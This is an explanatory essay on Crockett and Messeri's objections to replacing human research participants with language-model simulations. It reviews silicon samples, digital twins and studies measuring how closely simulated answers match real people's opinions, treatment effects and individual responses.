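# Crockett and Messeri on Replacing Human Research Participants with Language Models

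## What would it mean to replace a research participant with a language model?

In 2023 the psychologist M. J. Crockett and the anthropologist Lisa Messeri circulated a preprint, a paper released before journal review, titled "Should large language models replace human participants?" A large language model is a computer program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, so it can continue almost any text a user types; ChatGPT runs on one. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists had begun to propose using these programs to supply the answers that researchers normally collect from people in surveys and experiments. Most of them were asking whether this could work, but Crockett and Messeri asked whether it should be done, which is a question about both accuracy and the purpose of research on people.

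Crockett trained in psychobiology and experimental psychology, directs the Crockett Lab at Princeton University, and does not oppose the technology itself. In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, Crockett (2026) describes using machine learning to study public debate on social media, and watching the wider rush to automate research with "excitement and alarm". Messeri is an associate professor of sociocultural anthropology at Yale University and studies how communities of experts build new fields of knowledge. In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Messeri recalled that the two had been trading examples of lofty promises about AI in science for some time, and that the claims about replacing human subjects convinced them to write.

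In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) named this idea the AI Surrogate, a vision of AI generating data in place of whatever it simulates, whether a person, a medical image or a stretch of DNA. They capitalize "Surrogate" to signal that people are choosing this future and could choose another. They fear a scientific monoculture, in which one kind of method, question or viewpoint crowds out the others. They also fear a loss of standpoints, the perspectives that come from a person's social position and shape what that person notices, asks and knows. Their later paper, *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, adds the illusion of generalizability, the belief that findings apply more widely than they do.

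### Making a simulated participant

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer a study's questions as a described person would. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reduces the method to a three-part prompt: a description of a person, then the study material, then a question. For an invented survey item about closing a city's main street to cars on Sundays, the description could be "I am 58, I live in Ohio and I drive to work." The study material could be "My city plans to close its main street to cars every Sunday." The question could be phrased as a sentence for the model to finish: "Asked whether I support or oppose the plan, I say that I".

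The model now computes a probability for every possible next word given all the words before it, $p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$. The software draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the researcher replaces the Ohio driver with a 23-year-old cyclist, the prompt and the probabilities change, but the model stays the same.

For a question with fixed options, the researcher can read the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling answers. If the model assigns 0.54 to "support", 0.36 to "oppose" and the remaining 0.10 to words that match neither option, dividing by the usable total of 0.90 gives 60% support and 40% opposition. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, call that total the validity rate. They reworded their prompts until it was close to 1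 and only then looked at the results, so that they could not tune the wording to get the finding they hoped for. This matters because small changes in phrasing can shift a model's output substantially.

Each run gives one answer, so the researcher runs the prompt many times, usually with many different descriptions. A set of simulated participants built to resemble a human population is called a silicon sample. A simulated participant built from data about one real individual is called a digital twin. To turn the survey into an experiment, the researcher adds a sentence to half of the prompts, such as "Local shopkeepers oppose the closure." The treatment effect is the difference between the average responses with and without that sentence.

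The remaining step is to compare the simulated answers with people's. The researcher puts the same item to a human sample and checks whether the averages, the spread of answers, the differences between groups and the treatment effect match. The researcher can also use the human answers to correct the simulated ones statistically, which is called calibration. Without any human data, "60% support" describes how one model continues one prompt, and the researcher can't tell whether it also describes opinion in Ohio.

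### The proposals

The silicon sample comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They started from the common criticism that language models reproduce the prejudices in their training text. They argued that a model contains the biases of many groups, and that a researcher can elicit a particular group's biases with the right description. Algorithmic fidelity is their term for how accurately the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in real subpopulations.

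People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any electorate. Let $V$ be a vote and $B$ a person's background. The model's overall picture of voting combines $P(V \mid B)$, how people of a given background vote, with $P(B)$, how common each background is in the training text. Because $P(B)$ is badly skewed, Argyle and colleagues took the backgrounds from the American National Election Studies, a large representative survey of US citizens, and used the model only for $P(V \mid B)$. This corrects the make-up of the sample, but not the model's errors about how a particular group votes. They were clear that researchers have to test for those errors separately for each topic.

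For the voting study, they wrote a first-person backstory for each survey respondent that included race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and churchgoing. They then compared the model's predicted vote with the vote the respondent had reported.

| Election | Republican vote, silicon sample | Republican vote, survey | Match, all respondents | Match, strong partisans | Match, independents |
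|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 97% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 97% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 97% | 53% |

The match is close, and in 2022 it surprised people. Part of it is easy to achieve, though, because the backstory states the respondent's party, and anyone told that a voter is a strong Republican can guess their vote. For pure independents, where party gives no help, the model did little better than a coin toss. (Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists find this group hard to predict as well.) The trend over time is a bigger problem. Between 2016 and 2020 the Republican share fell by six and a half points in the survey but rose by four in the silicon sample, so a researcher with only the silicon sample would have reported a swing in the wrong direction. This may be partly because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 and the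 2020 backstories lacked two of the earlier items.

In another of their studies, the model listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as survey respondents had done. The model's part of the study cost $29. The team hired 2,873 people to judge the lists, and these judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the model's. The judges were somewhat better at guessing the writer's party from the human lists (60.1% correct against 52.8%, where chance is 33%), so the model's lists carried less information about party.

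Aher and colleagues tested whether a language model could reproduce what people do in experiments. They suspected this would be harder than reproducing survey answers, since people's actions sometimes contradict what they say. They varied the simulated participants only by name, pairing "Mr." or "Ms." with 500 surnames from five racial groups in US census data. In one of their four experiments, the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. With the largest model they tried on this game, simulated responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted a dollar or less, much as people do. Smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. In the large model, simulated men accepted $2 from a woman 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted $2 from a man 20% of the time.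 Human studies do report gender differences in this game, but not consistently, and a forty-point gap may reflect stereotypes in the training text more than how people bargain.

Their best-known rerun was of Stanley Milgram's obedience study, published in 1963, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person electric shocks of rising strength, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the participants did not know it. In the simulation, the program described each stage and the model wrote what the participant did next. The same model was then prompted to classify that action as obedience or refusal. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 people (65%) in Milgram's original. Scientific American reports that 75% administered 300 volts or more, which understates the result. Nearly all the simulated participants who stopped did so after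 the 300-volt mark, where the victim starts pounding on the wall. Milgram's participants had also begun to refuse in numbers at that point.

The model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's study. Aher and colleagues therefore invented a parallel scenario, in which participants keep a sleepy driver awake by submerging the driver in water. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued after the victim stopped responding. This makes word-for-word recall a less likely explanation, but it cannot show that the simulation is accurate, since nobody has run the driver experiment on people. They also concede that the two scenarios are fundamentally similar.

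The fourth experiment failed, and it may be the most instructive. In an earlier study, people asked for the melting point of aluminum in degrees Celsius gave a median answer of 240, and their guesses varied by hundreds of degrees. The correct answer is 660, and most simulated participants in the larger models gave exactly that. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion. They found it was stronger in newer models, including GPT-4, and tentatively blamed the extra training that companies use to make models truthful and helpful, which may also make them worse at imitating people who don't know the answer.

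Psychologists took up the idea in the summer of 2023. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, gave GPT-3.5 a set of 464 moral scenarios from five published papers, ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. They first showed the model 16 other scenarios as examples, then compared its ratings with the average human rating of each scenario. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly. Kurt Gray, the senior author, had expected experiments to be off limits to machines. If the model gives the answers people would, he asked in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), "do you need to give it to humans anyway?"

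The figure compares averages, so it doesn't measure how much people disagree about a given scenario. A model can also rank scenarios much as people do while rating particular acts too harshly or too leniently. GPT-3.5 rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did and, unlike people, did not rate it as wrong for coaches to cheer for the opposing team. Dillion and colleagues called their result an anecdote. They also suspected that moral judgment might be an unusually easy case, because it depends so much on features that a text states outright, such as whether somebody meant to do harm.

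Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues proposed a wider range of uses in *Science* in June 2023. They wrote that language models might replace human participants in data collection, play the researcher's planted accomplice in a group experiment, argue the positions of rival schools of thought in a policy debate, or populate a simulated society in which researchers could watch misinformation spread. At a minimum, simulated participants could generate hypotheses for researchers to confirm in people.

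### What the proposers hoped to gain, and where they drew the line

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, gathered sixteen such proposals, three of them commercial products, and counted the reasons given for them. Fourteen cited speed and scale, eight cited cost, eight cited including more kinds of people, and six cited protecting participants from harm. Agnew and colleagues criticize the idea but grant that the savings are real. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) mentions a project that spent $2,125 on exploratory work with simulated participants, which would have cost an estimated $375,000 with people.

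Most psychology samples come from WEIRD populations (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Grossmann and colleagues thought that models trained on the writing of millions might represent humanity better than the usual convenience sample, though Crockett and Messeri objected in their preprint that the training text is skewed toward the same populations. Researchers also hope models could prevent harm. Aher and colleagues suggested that future models might help work out what to say to a suicidal person, since people could die if an experiment on that question failed. Grossmann and colleagues gave the examples of space travel and of studies of online sexual predators that would otherwise expose participants to trauma.

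None of these academic teams proposed to do away with human participants. Dillion and colleagues expected that models would probably never fully replace people but could supplement them by helping researchers try out early ideas, pilot questionnaire items and run an extra check on a finished human study. They advised researchers to let simulated data shift their beliefs only slightly. They also warned that a model tends to reduce the variety of human opinion to a single typical answer, so that any one model amounts to a single participant. This is hard to reconcile with the silicon sample, which is meant to draw many participants from one model. Grossmann and colleagues worried that companies rarely disclose how they train their models, and that engineers work to remove social prejudice from a model's output, while a social scientist studying prejudice needs it left in. Argyle and colleagues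 went further than either team, writing that once tests had established a model's fidelity on a topic, researchers could use it before collecting human data or where no human data existed.

Researchers might replace participants with a language model to save money, to study people who are hard to reach, or to protect participants from harm. A pilot on simulated participants saves money even when a human study follows, because researchers can drop weak questions before paying people to answer them. But when people are hard to recruit, or an experiment is too dangerous to run, there are no human answers to check the simulation against. Dillion and colleagues had already given an example. They wrote that models cannot reproduce the judgments of the Hadza of Tanzania because the training text does not represent Hadza culture. The Hadza are also among the people whom psychologists at Western universities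 have the most trouble reaching.

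## Why do Crockett and Messeri object?

Dillion and colleagues treated groups such as the Hadza as a limit on what simulation could do, but Crockett and Messeri see a problem with the whole idea, because the people language models represent worst are mostly the people psychologists already overlook. Sohail and Zhang (2025) report in *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences* that Crockett and Messeri described the training text as "HYPER-WEIRD" in their 2023 preprint. Besides the usual WEIRD skew, the text favors attitudes that are hegemonic (the views of dominant groups), young and publicly expressed. People who hold a view but never post it add nothing to the training text, however common the view is.

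The preprint also advised researchers to ask whether and why to use a new technology, as well as how. The first two questions come before any test of accuracy. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) cites the preprint for this advice and gives brain scanning as a cautionary example. Early users reported so many spurious results that one team scanned a dead salmon to demonstrate the problem, and found apparently significant brain activity.

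Crockett and Messeri made their other arguments in later papers. Their argument about monocultures appeared in 2024, their argument about generalizability in 2025, and Crockett's fullest criticism of commercial models in 2026.

### Whose answers are they?

In their 2024 paper, Messeri and Crockett argue that a model reflects the standpoints of its engineers and of the people who wrote its training text. They describe an illusion of objectivity, in which scientists overlook this. Scientists who want software to review papers may believe that it has no standpoint, while those who want simulated participants may believe that a model can represent every standpoint.

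They support this by pointing out that for a long time scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared outlook for an unbiased "view from nowhere". Scientists recognized the mistake only when people from other backgrounds joined the profession. A model that will answer in the voice of any group could bring the mistake back, because every group would seem to be represented.

Crockett and Messeri cite evidence that applies better to scientists than to participants. It includes findings that diverse teams solve problems better and produce more highly cited research, and that scientists' race and gender correlate with the topics they choose. These findings are a good reason not to automate the work of scientists. But researchers can find out whether a silicon sample misrepresents the people it imitates only by comparing its answers with those people's answers.

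Describing a group in the prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. If almost nobody from a village has written anything that reached the training text, adding "I live in this village" to the prompt won't recover the villagers' opinions. This is an objection to Argyle and colleagues' earlier argument that, with the right description, a model will answer like whichever group a researcher wants.

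Running the prompt many times doesn't supply the missing variety either. Abdurahman and colleagues compare it to asking one participant the same question over and over. The model gives each possible answer a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Here $T$, the temperature, is a setting the researcher can often choose. Suppose that at $T = 1$ the model gives "agree" a probability of 90% and "disagree" 10%, or odds of 9 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, so they fall to 3 to 1 and the simulated answers split 75 to 25. The researcher has produced more disagreement without learning how much people disagree. Varying the descriptions is better, but it works only to the extent that the model has learned how the described people differ.

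### From American survey data to people no survey reached

An invented example shows how a close match between a model's answers and people's answers can mislead. Researchers ask 1,000 Americans online whether they would take a sick child to a clinic before asking a relative for advice, and 70% say yes. In a silicon sample built from descriptions of those respondents, 71% say yes. The researchers then replace these with descriptions of people who have never used the internet or answered a survey, and 64% of the new sample say yes.

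Perhaps 20% of those people would really go to the clinic first, or perhaps 90% would. The comparison with Americans comes out at 70 against 71 in either case. If $M$ is the match and $\theta$ is the true share among the unreached people, then

$$P(M \mid \theta = 0.2) = P(M \mid \theta = 0.9)$$

and the same holds for any other value of $\theta$. By Bayes' rule, seeing the match should leave the researchers' beliefs about $\theta$ exactly where they were.

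The researchers have to assume that what the model got right about Americans carries over to other groups. A model's success with twenty groups is some reason to trust it with another, but only if the new group resembles the earlier ones. People whom surveys miss are often missing from the training text for the same reasons, such as having no internet connection or speaking a language that few people write. Abdurahman and colleagues report that, where researchers have been able to check, the link between model and human answers weakens as the human samples become less WEIRD.

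The number of people involved is large. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) cites a figure of 37% for the share of the world's population that had never used the internet, and adds that training text is also unlikely to represent cultures that prize oral traditions over written ones. Suppose, generously, that the American figure of 70% held for everybody else. The world figure would then be

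$$0.63 \times 0.70 + 0.37\,\theta$$

which is 44% if $\theta = 0$ and 81% if $\theta = 1$. Putting in the model's 64% for $\theta$ gives 68%. A reader could easily take 68% for a finding about humanity, when the human data (even on that generous assumption) support only "somewhere between 44% and 81%". This is the kind of mistake Crockett and Messeri have in mind when they write about illusions of generalizability.

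Language models also can't represent people in the future. Agnew and colleagues use the term "value lock-in" for the way a trained model keeps the attitudes of the period its text came from. For example, they say, a model trained on text from before 2018 would not predict how social media users' worries about privacy changed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March of that year.

### Cheap methods and the questions they favor

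Messeri and Crockett's second worry is about which studies researchers will choose to run. They cite the move to online research as a precedent. Because questionnaires are easy to put online and observation is not, measures that ask people about themselves became more common than measures of what people do, without anyone having to decide that behavior was less interesting.

Simulated participants could further narrow the range of questions scientists study. Agnew and colleagues note that psychologists have long relied on reaction times, facial expressions and pupil dilation, none of which a text model naturally produces. Messeri and Crockett add that turning human life into numbers removes local detail, so questions that depend on such detail would receive less attention. They call the result a monoculture of knowing. It comes with an illusion of exploratory breadth, in which scientists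 mistake the hypotheses their tools can test for all the hypotheses there are.

The way researchers check simulations could reinforce psychology's overuse of online questionnaires from WEIRD populations. Researchers need human data for comparison, and these questionnaires are cheap and plentiful. Psychologists can therefore come to trust a model because it reproduces their results, which encourages more studies of the same kind. *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* warns that investment in simulated participants could entrench narrow research practices in a field that hoped to broaden its samples. Simulations may also create demand for other kinds of automation. Messeri and Crockett expect that large sets of simulated data would need automated analysis, and that the extra papers would need automated review.

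This is a forecast about how institutions will behave, and it depends on simulated studies displacing human ones. A laboratory could instead spend the savings from simulated pilots on fieldwork with a wider range of people. But the incentives don't obviously favor that outcome. Messeri and Crockett note that papers using AI tools attract more citations, which gives researchers a reason to pick questions that suit the tools.

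### Predicting an answer without explaining it

Even an accurate simulation may not help a psychologist explain anything. Messeri and Crockett warn of the prediction–explanation fallacy, in which scientists treat a model built to predict an outcome as an explanation of how the outcome comes about. A very accurate model may work nothing like the process that produced the data. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* includes the same error under the name "interpreting alignment as explanation".

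In the Ultimatum Game, a person who rejects $2 out of $10 may be angry at the proposer, or may not want to look like a pushover. To find out which, an experimenter could tell some participants that a computer had made the offer at random. If rejections fall, anger at an unfair person becomes a more likely explanation. With simulated participants, the experimenter can add the same information to the prompt and may see the same fall, but the result shows only how that information changes the model's next words.

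This objection doesn't apply when someone needs only a forecast. A charity choosing between two fundraising letters needs to know which will bring in more money, but not why. The objection does apply when a researcher publishes the forecast as a finding about the mind. Steve Bickley, of the School of Economics and Finance at QUT in Australia, applies Messeri and Crockett's warning to a study in which GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results of US survey experiments. He writes that useful forecasts "are not the same as understanding". Messeri and Crockett think it is easy to confuse the two, and cite experiments in which people who searched the internet for explanations then overestimated their own understanding.

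### Models that companies control

Crockett's 2026 essay is mostly about who owns the tools. Crockett writes that OpenAI has not disclosed what data it trained its GPT models on, and that engineers at such companies adjust their models behind the scenes, so the outputs change unpredictably. Crockett concludes that social scientists cannot build reproducible research on these models.

For simulated participants, this causes two practical problems. If researchers test a model against human answers in March and the company alters it in June, the test no longer applies to the model they are using. Researchers also can't check whether the survey's results were in the training text, which was already a worry with Milgram's study. Human populations change too, but that change is part of what social scientists want to study.

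Crockett also worries about research funding. As public funding shrinks, more social scientists are turning to technology companies for support, which gives them reasons to ask questions that automated tools can handle and that the companies will like. The essay describes these incentives but doesn't measure how much they have already affected research.

### What they accept and what they recommend

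Messeri and Crockett (2024) accept some uses of AI in research, and see little risk in using it for routine emails or for code that a researcher could have written unaided. Crockett sounded stricter in the Scientific American interview. Asked which research AI tools could not address, Crockett named "any research about human thought and behavior", along with qualitative research. Crockett probably meant that AI can help analyze evidence about people but cannot supply it, since a literal reading would rule out Crockett's own machine-learning studies of how people express moral outrage online.

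Crockett and Messeri advise individual researchers to be clear about why they want to use AI and to work in teams with varied backgrounds and training. Crockett (2026) recommends building tools for specific scientific tasks instead of general-purpose systems, and using open-source models with transparent documentation. Crockett also wants continued investment in qualitative and ethnographic work, and disclosure of conflicts of interest from industry funding. In the interview, Crockett suggested that funders, journal editors and universities might need to reserve resources for research that AI tools can't do.

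Most of this is addressed to institutions. It is less useful to a psychologist who already has a silicon sample and wants to know how much human data would make it trustworthy.

### The charge that they conflate two uses

*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri's paper on generalizability, calls their critique "correct but incomplete". It accepts that simulated participants can entrench WEIRD samples and tasks stripped of their context. But it argues that Crockett and Messeri conflate using language models to replace participants with using them to make it easier to study a wider range of people. On this view, psychologists have failed to generalize because historical populations are inaccessible, cross-cultural studies are expensive, and marginalized communities resist conventional recruitment. Models could lower those barriers if researchers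 paired them with checks against human data, and the reply offers a decision framework for telling when models do this.

The distinction is sound. A model that drafts translations of a questionnaire into forty languages, with native speakers correcting each draft, helps researchers reach more people and doesn't answer in anyone's place. But the charge of conflation is only partly fair. Crockett and Messeri's definition of the AI Surrogate doesn't cover translation, and Crockett's recommendation of task-specific tools is close to the reply's position. A fairer criticism is that Crockett and Messeri say little about what such tools might do for research on neglected groups.

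Human checks would also work better for some of the reply's three barriers than for others. With enough money and patience, researchers can get some answers from people in distant countries or wary communities and compare a model's answers with them, but they can't survey eighteenth-century farmers. A model could help historians sort the farmers' letters, with human readers checking a portion of the results. If it answers a modern questionnaire on the farmers' behalf, however, it is a surrogate, and researchers can't check its answers against the farmers' own.

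### Which objections would a better model remove?

Agnew and colleagues separate practical obstacles, which technical progress may overcome, from conflicts that would remain however good the models became. They count false statements, outdated attitudes, poor imitation of minority opinion and the restriction to text as practical obstacles. Models that handle images and sound might eventually deal with some of the measures that text leaves out. Their deeper objection is that people lose their say in research when a model takes their place, no matter how accurate the model is.

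Messeri and Crockett are less optimistic about technical progress. They expect the risks they describe to persist in more sophisticated models, and possibly to grow as the models seem more human and scientists trust them more. That is too sweeping for some of their objections. A better model could give a more realistic spread of answers, and could imitate more accurately the groups that have left plenty of text behind. The problems of secrecy and unannounced changes don't even require a better model, since a researcher can download an open one, keep a copy and run the same version years later. (An open model may still come without a full account of its training text, which is why Crockett asks for documentation too.)

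The unreached people in the clinic example are a harder case. Making a model more capable does not create information about them, so someone has to go and ask them. A modest human sample might then be enough to correct the simulation, but the people in that sample would provide the evidence that the correction was right. Using models to explain how people think has a similar limit. A future model might reach its answers in much the way people do, but psychologists would need experiments on people to find out whether it did.

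Better models could narrow research further, because psychologists might be more willing to give up human studies for a simulation that was usually right than for one that was wrong half the time. They would then have fewer human studies in which to notice the simulation's remaining errors.

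## How closely do simulated answers match those of real people?

GPT-4 is about as good as human forecasters at predicting which message in an American survey experiment will work best. But digital twins built from hundreds of a person's own answers are barely more accurate than guesses based on age, income and a few other facts. Both results come from large studies, and both are probably right, because predicting an average effect is a different task from predicting one person's answer.

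The invented plan to close a main street on Sundays shows how this can happen. Suppose half the town drives and half cycles, and that 30% of drivers and 70% of cyclists support the plan, so the town is split evenly. A silicon sample that puts support at 5% among drivers and 95% among cyclists gets overall support exactly right but is wrong by 25 points for each group. Now suppose the sentence about shopkeepers lowers support by four points in both groups, among both real and simulated people. The simulation also gets the treatment effect right, because its errors are the same in both conditions and cancel out when the researcher subtracts one condition's results from the other's.

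A model can get better at guessing individual answers while getting worse at showing how much people disagree. If a researcher knows only that somebody cycles, the best guess is that they support the plan, and it will be right 70% of the time. But a sample made up of these guesses would show every cyclist in favor.

### Treatment effects

The strongest evidence for simulation comes from Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 answer as a sample of Americans would in each condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. The correlation was 0.85, which equaled or beat the accuracy of human forecasters. The predictions therefore account for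 roughly 72% of the variation in the real effects (0.85 squared).

*Nature* published the study in 2026, with a slightly different archive of 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Many of the experiments were published after GPT-4's training text ended, so the model can't have remembered all the results. Steve Bickley of QUT says the main limits are that the experiments were all American and text-based, and that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as big as the real ones. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

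A correlation doesn't reveal that kind of exaggeration. If three messages really shift opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the correlation is still 1. A charity choosing among the messages would still pick the right one. But a researcher using the predictions to plan an experiment would recruit too few people, because the number of participants needed is roughly proportional to $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the size of the effect in standard deviations. If the predicted effect is twice the true one, the researcher will recruit about a quarter of the people the study needs.

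GPT-4, released in 2023, is far behind the models of late 2026, but newer models also exaggerate effects. Park, Zou and colleagues have since rerun the study from their 2024 paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, on Claude Opus 5.5, a current model. The study put 1,052 US adults and a simulated version of each through five published experiments. Simulations given only demographic facts inflated the effects by a median factor of 8.2. Adding each person's survey answers and a two-hour interview reduced this to 4.9. The simulated and real effects still correlated at 0.92, though a figure based on five experiments could easily change.

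Models also do worse when an effect depends on another factor. *The AI interviewer* summarizes a study in which Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 repeat 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, which are overall differences between conditions, but only 47% of the interactions. If the shopkeepers' objection swayed drivers but not cyclists, that would be an interaction. Psychologists often care more about interactions than main effects because interactions help show when and why something happens.

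### Average opinion

In 2025 researchers from PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive reported that simulated shoppers reached about 90% of human test-retest reliability across 57 product surveys. Test-retest reliability measures how well people's answers agree with their own answers, or those of similar people, when researchers ask again. It makes a sensible ceiling, because nobody should expect a simulation to match people better than people match themselves. For product ratings, the comparison is a ratio of correlations:

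$$\frac{r_{\text{simulated, human}}}{r_{\text{human, human}}}$$

If two rounds of human ratings correlate at 0.80 and simulated ratings correlate with human ones at 0.72, the result is 90% (0.72 divided by 0.80). This figure measures how well the simulation ranks products by their average rating, and gives little information about any particular shopper. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, since one pays for consumer research and the other sells modeling services.

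A score of 90% can sound more impressive than it is unless it is compared with what a crude guess would score, as well as with 100%. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, twice, two weeks apart. People repeated their earlier answer 79.5% of the time. Guessing that everyone would give the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the human figure.

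Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has the opposite commercial interest. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the simulated answers in its first test came within four percentage points of the human results on frequently asked political questions. A second test had problems with other political questions and with other methods, such as training the model further on real people's answers. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the company calls the results of its first three studies largely discouraging. Models may do better on frequently asked questions because their training text includes published polls on them.

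An election offers a cleaner test, because the result can't be in the training text. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. The simulated data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while polling averages from the same day also missed by a lot, at 6.4 points. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

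The Pew Research Center, a nonprofit polling organization, reached a more negative conclusion in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of digital twins with high-quality polls and found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they report that the simulations made some answers look nearly universal. This can happen when a model gives each person the most likely answer, which turns a majority into unanimity, as in the example of the cyclists in the town.

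### Groups within a population

Pew's researchers also found that simulated respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. In the invented town, the same mistake did not change the overall figure, and Verasight saw something similar in real data. A researcher who checked only the overall result of its first test would have found a four-point error and missed the errors within subgroups, which averaged 10 points and rose to 30 points in the smallest ones.

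Using Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues measured how far a model overstates the link between ideology and other opinions. The correlation between real participants' attitudes and their ideology had an average strength of 0.26. It was 0.57 in simulations based on demographic facts and 0.38 in those that used interviews and survey answers.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson studied how four models speak for particular identities, comparing them with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Their paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The models tended to misportray a group by answering more as outsiders imagine its members would than as the members do. They also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than real members did.

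The three researchers argue that both problems come from how companies train models. Text online seldom states who wrote it, so a model has trouble distinguishing what a group's members write from what others write about them. Training also rewards the model for favoring likely answers over less common ones. The models they tested are now about three years old, but the first cause would apply to any model that learns mostly from text that doesn't identify its writers.

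Studies differ on which groups models represent worst. Pew found that its twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. Bickley reports that in the *Nature* study, GPT-4 did broadly well across groups but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. Both findings about Republicans may be right, because Pew compared opinions while the *Nature* study compared treatment effects. A model can misjudge a group's opinions and still correctly predict how a message changes them.

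### One person at a time

Digital twins are the hardest simulations to get right because each must match a particular person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report what is probably the most demanding test so far. They built each twin by giving GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, a person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. Then 1,784 of these people and their twins took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing misinformation to applying for jobs. The study has since appeared in *Science Advances*, and Gupta (2026) covered it for Science News in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

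The team measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers by the length of the scale, then subtracting the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is $1 - 1/6$, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and people's for each outcome.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
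|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with the full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Once the model had the demographic facts, the hundreds of extra answers made no significant difference to accuracy, but they did improve the correlation. For example, suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins also given the extra answers might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. A correlation of about 0.2 is still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the one between height and intelligence.

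The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were imitating. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes the stereotyping as answering like an average "woman" instead of an individual one. Some errors were consistently in one direction. Twins expressed more trust in other people and less objection to algorithmic hiring than the people they imitated. They also tended to answer factual questions correctly, much as Aher and colleagues' simulated participants did when asked for the melting point of aluminum.

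The twins also estimated averages poorly. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the squared error is about $0.12\sigma^2$, while the mean of $n$ randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. Peng and colleagues therefore calculate that asking about ten people would do roughly as well.

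The result doesn't seem to be due to the age of GPT-4.1, which is no longer a leading model. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of them beat the correlation of 0.232 that GPT-4.1 reached with its temperature set to zero.

Park and colleagues report more encouraging results. On General Social Survey questions, Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's answers 60.4% of the time when given demographic facts, 69.4% when given interviews, and 72.8% when given both interviews and surveys. People were 79.5% consistent with themselves, so interviews and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap left by demographic facts alone. Unlike Peng's twins, these simulations agreed more often with the person than with a model that had no information about that person. Money is also at stake, because Simile, a start-up based on this work, has raised $100 million.

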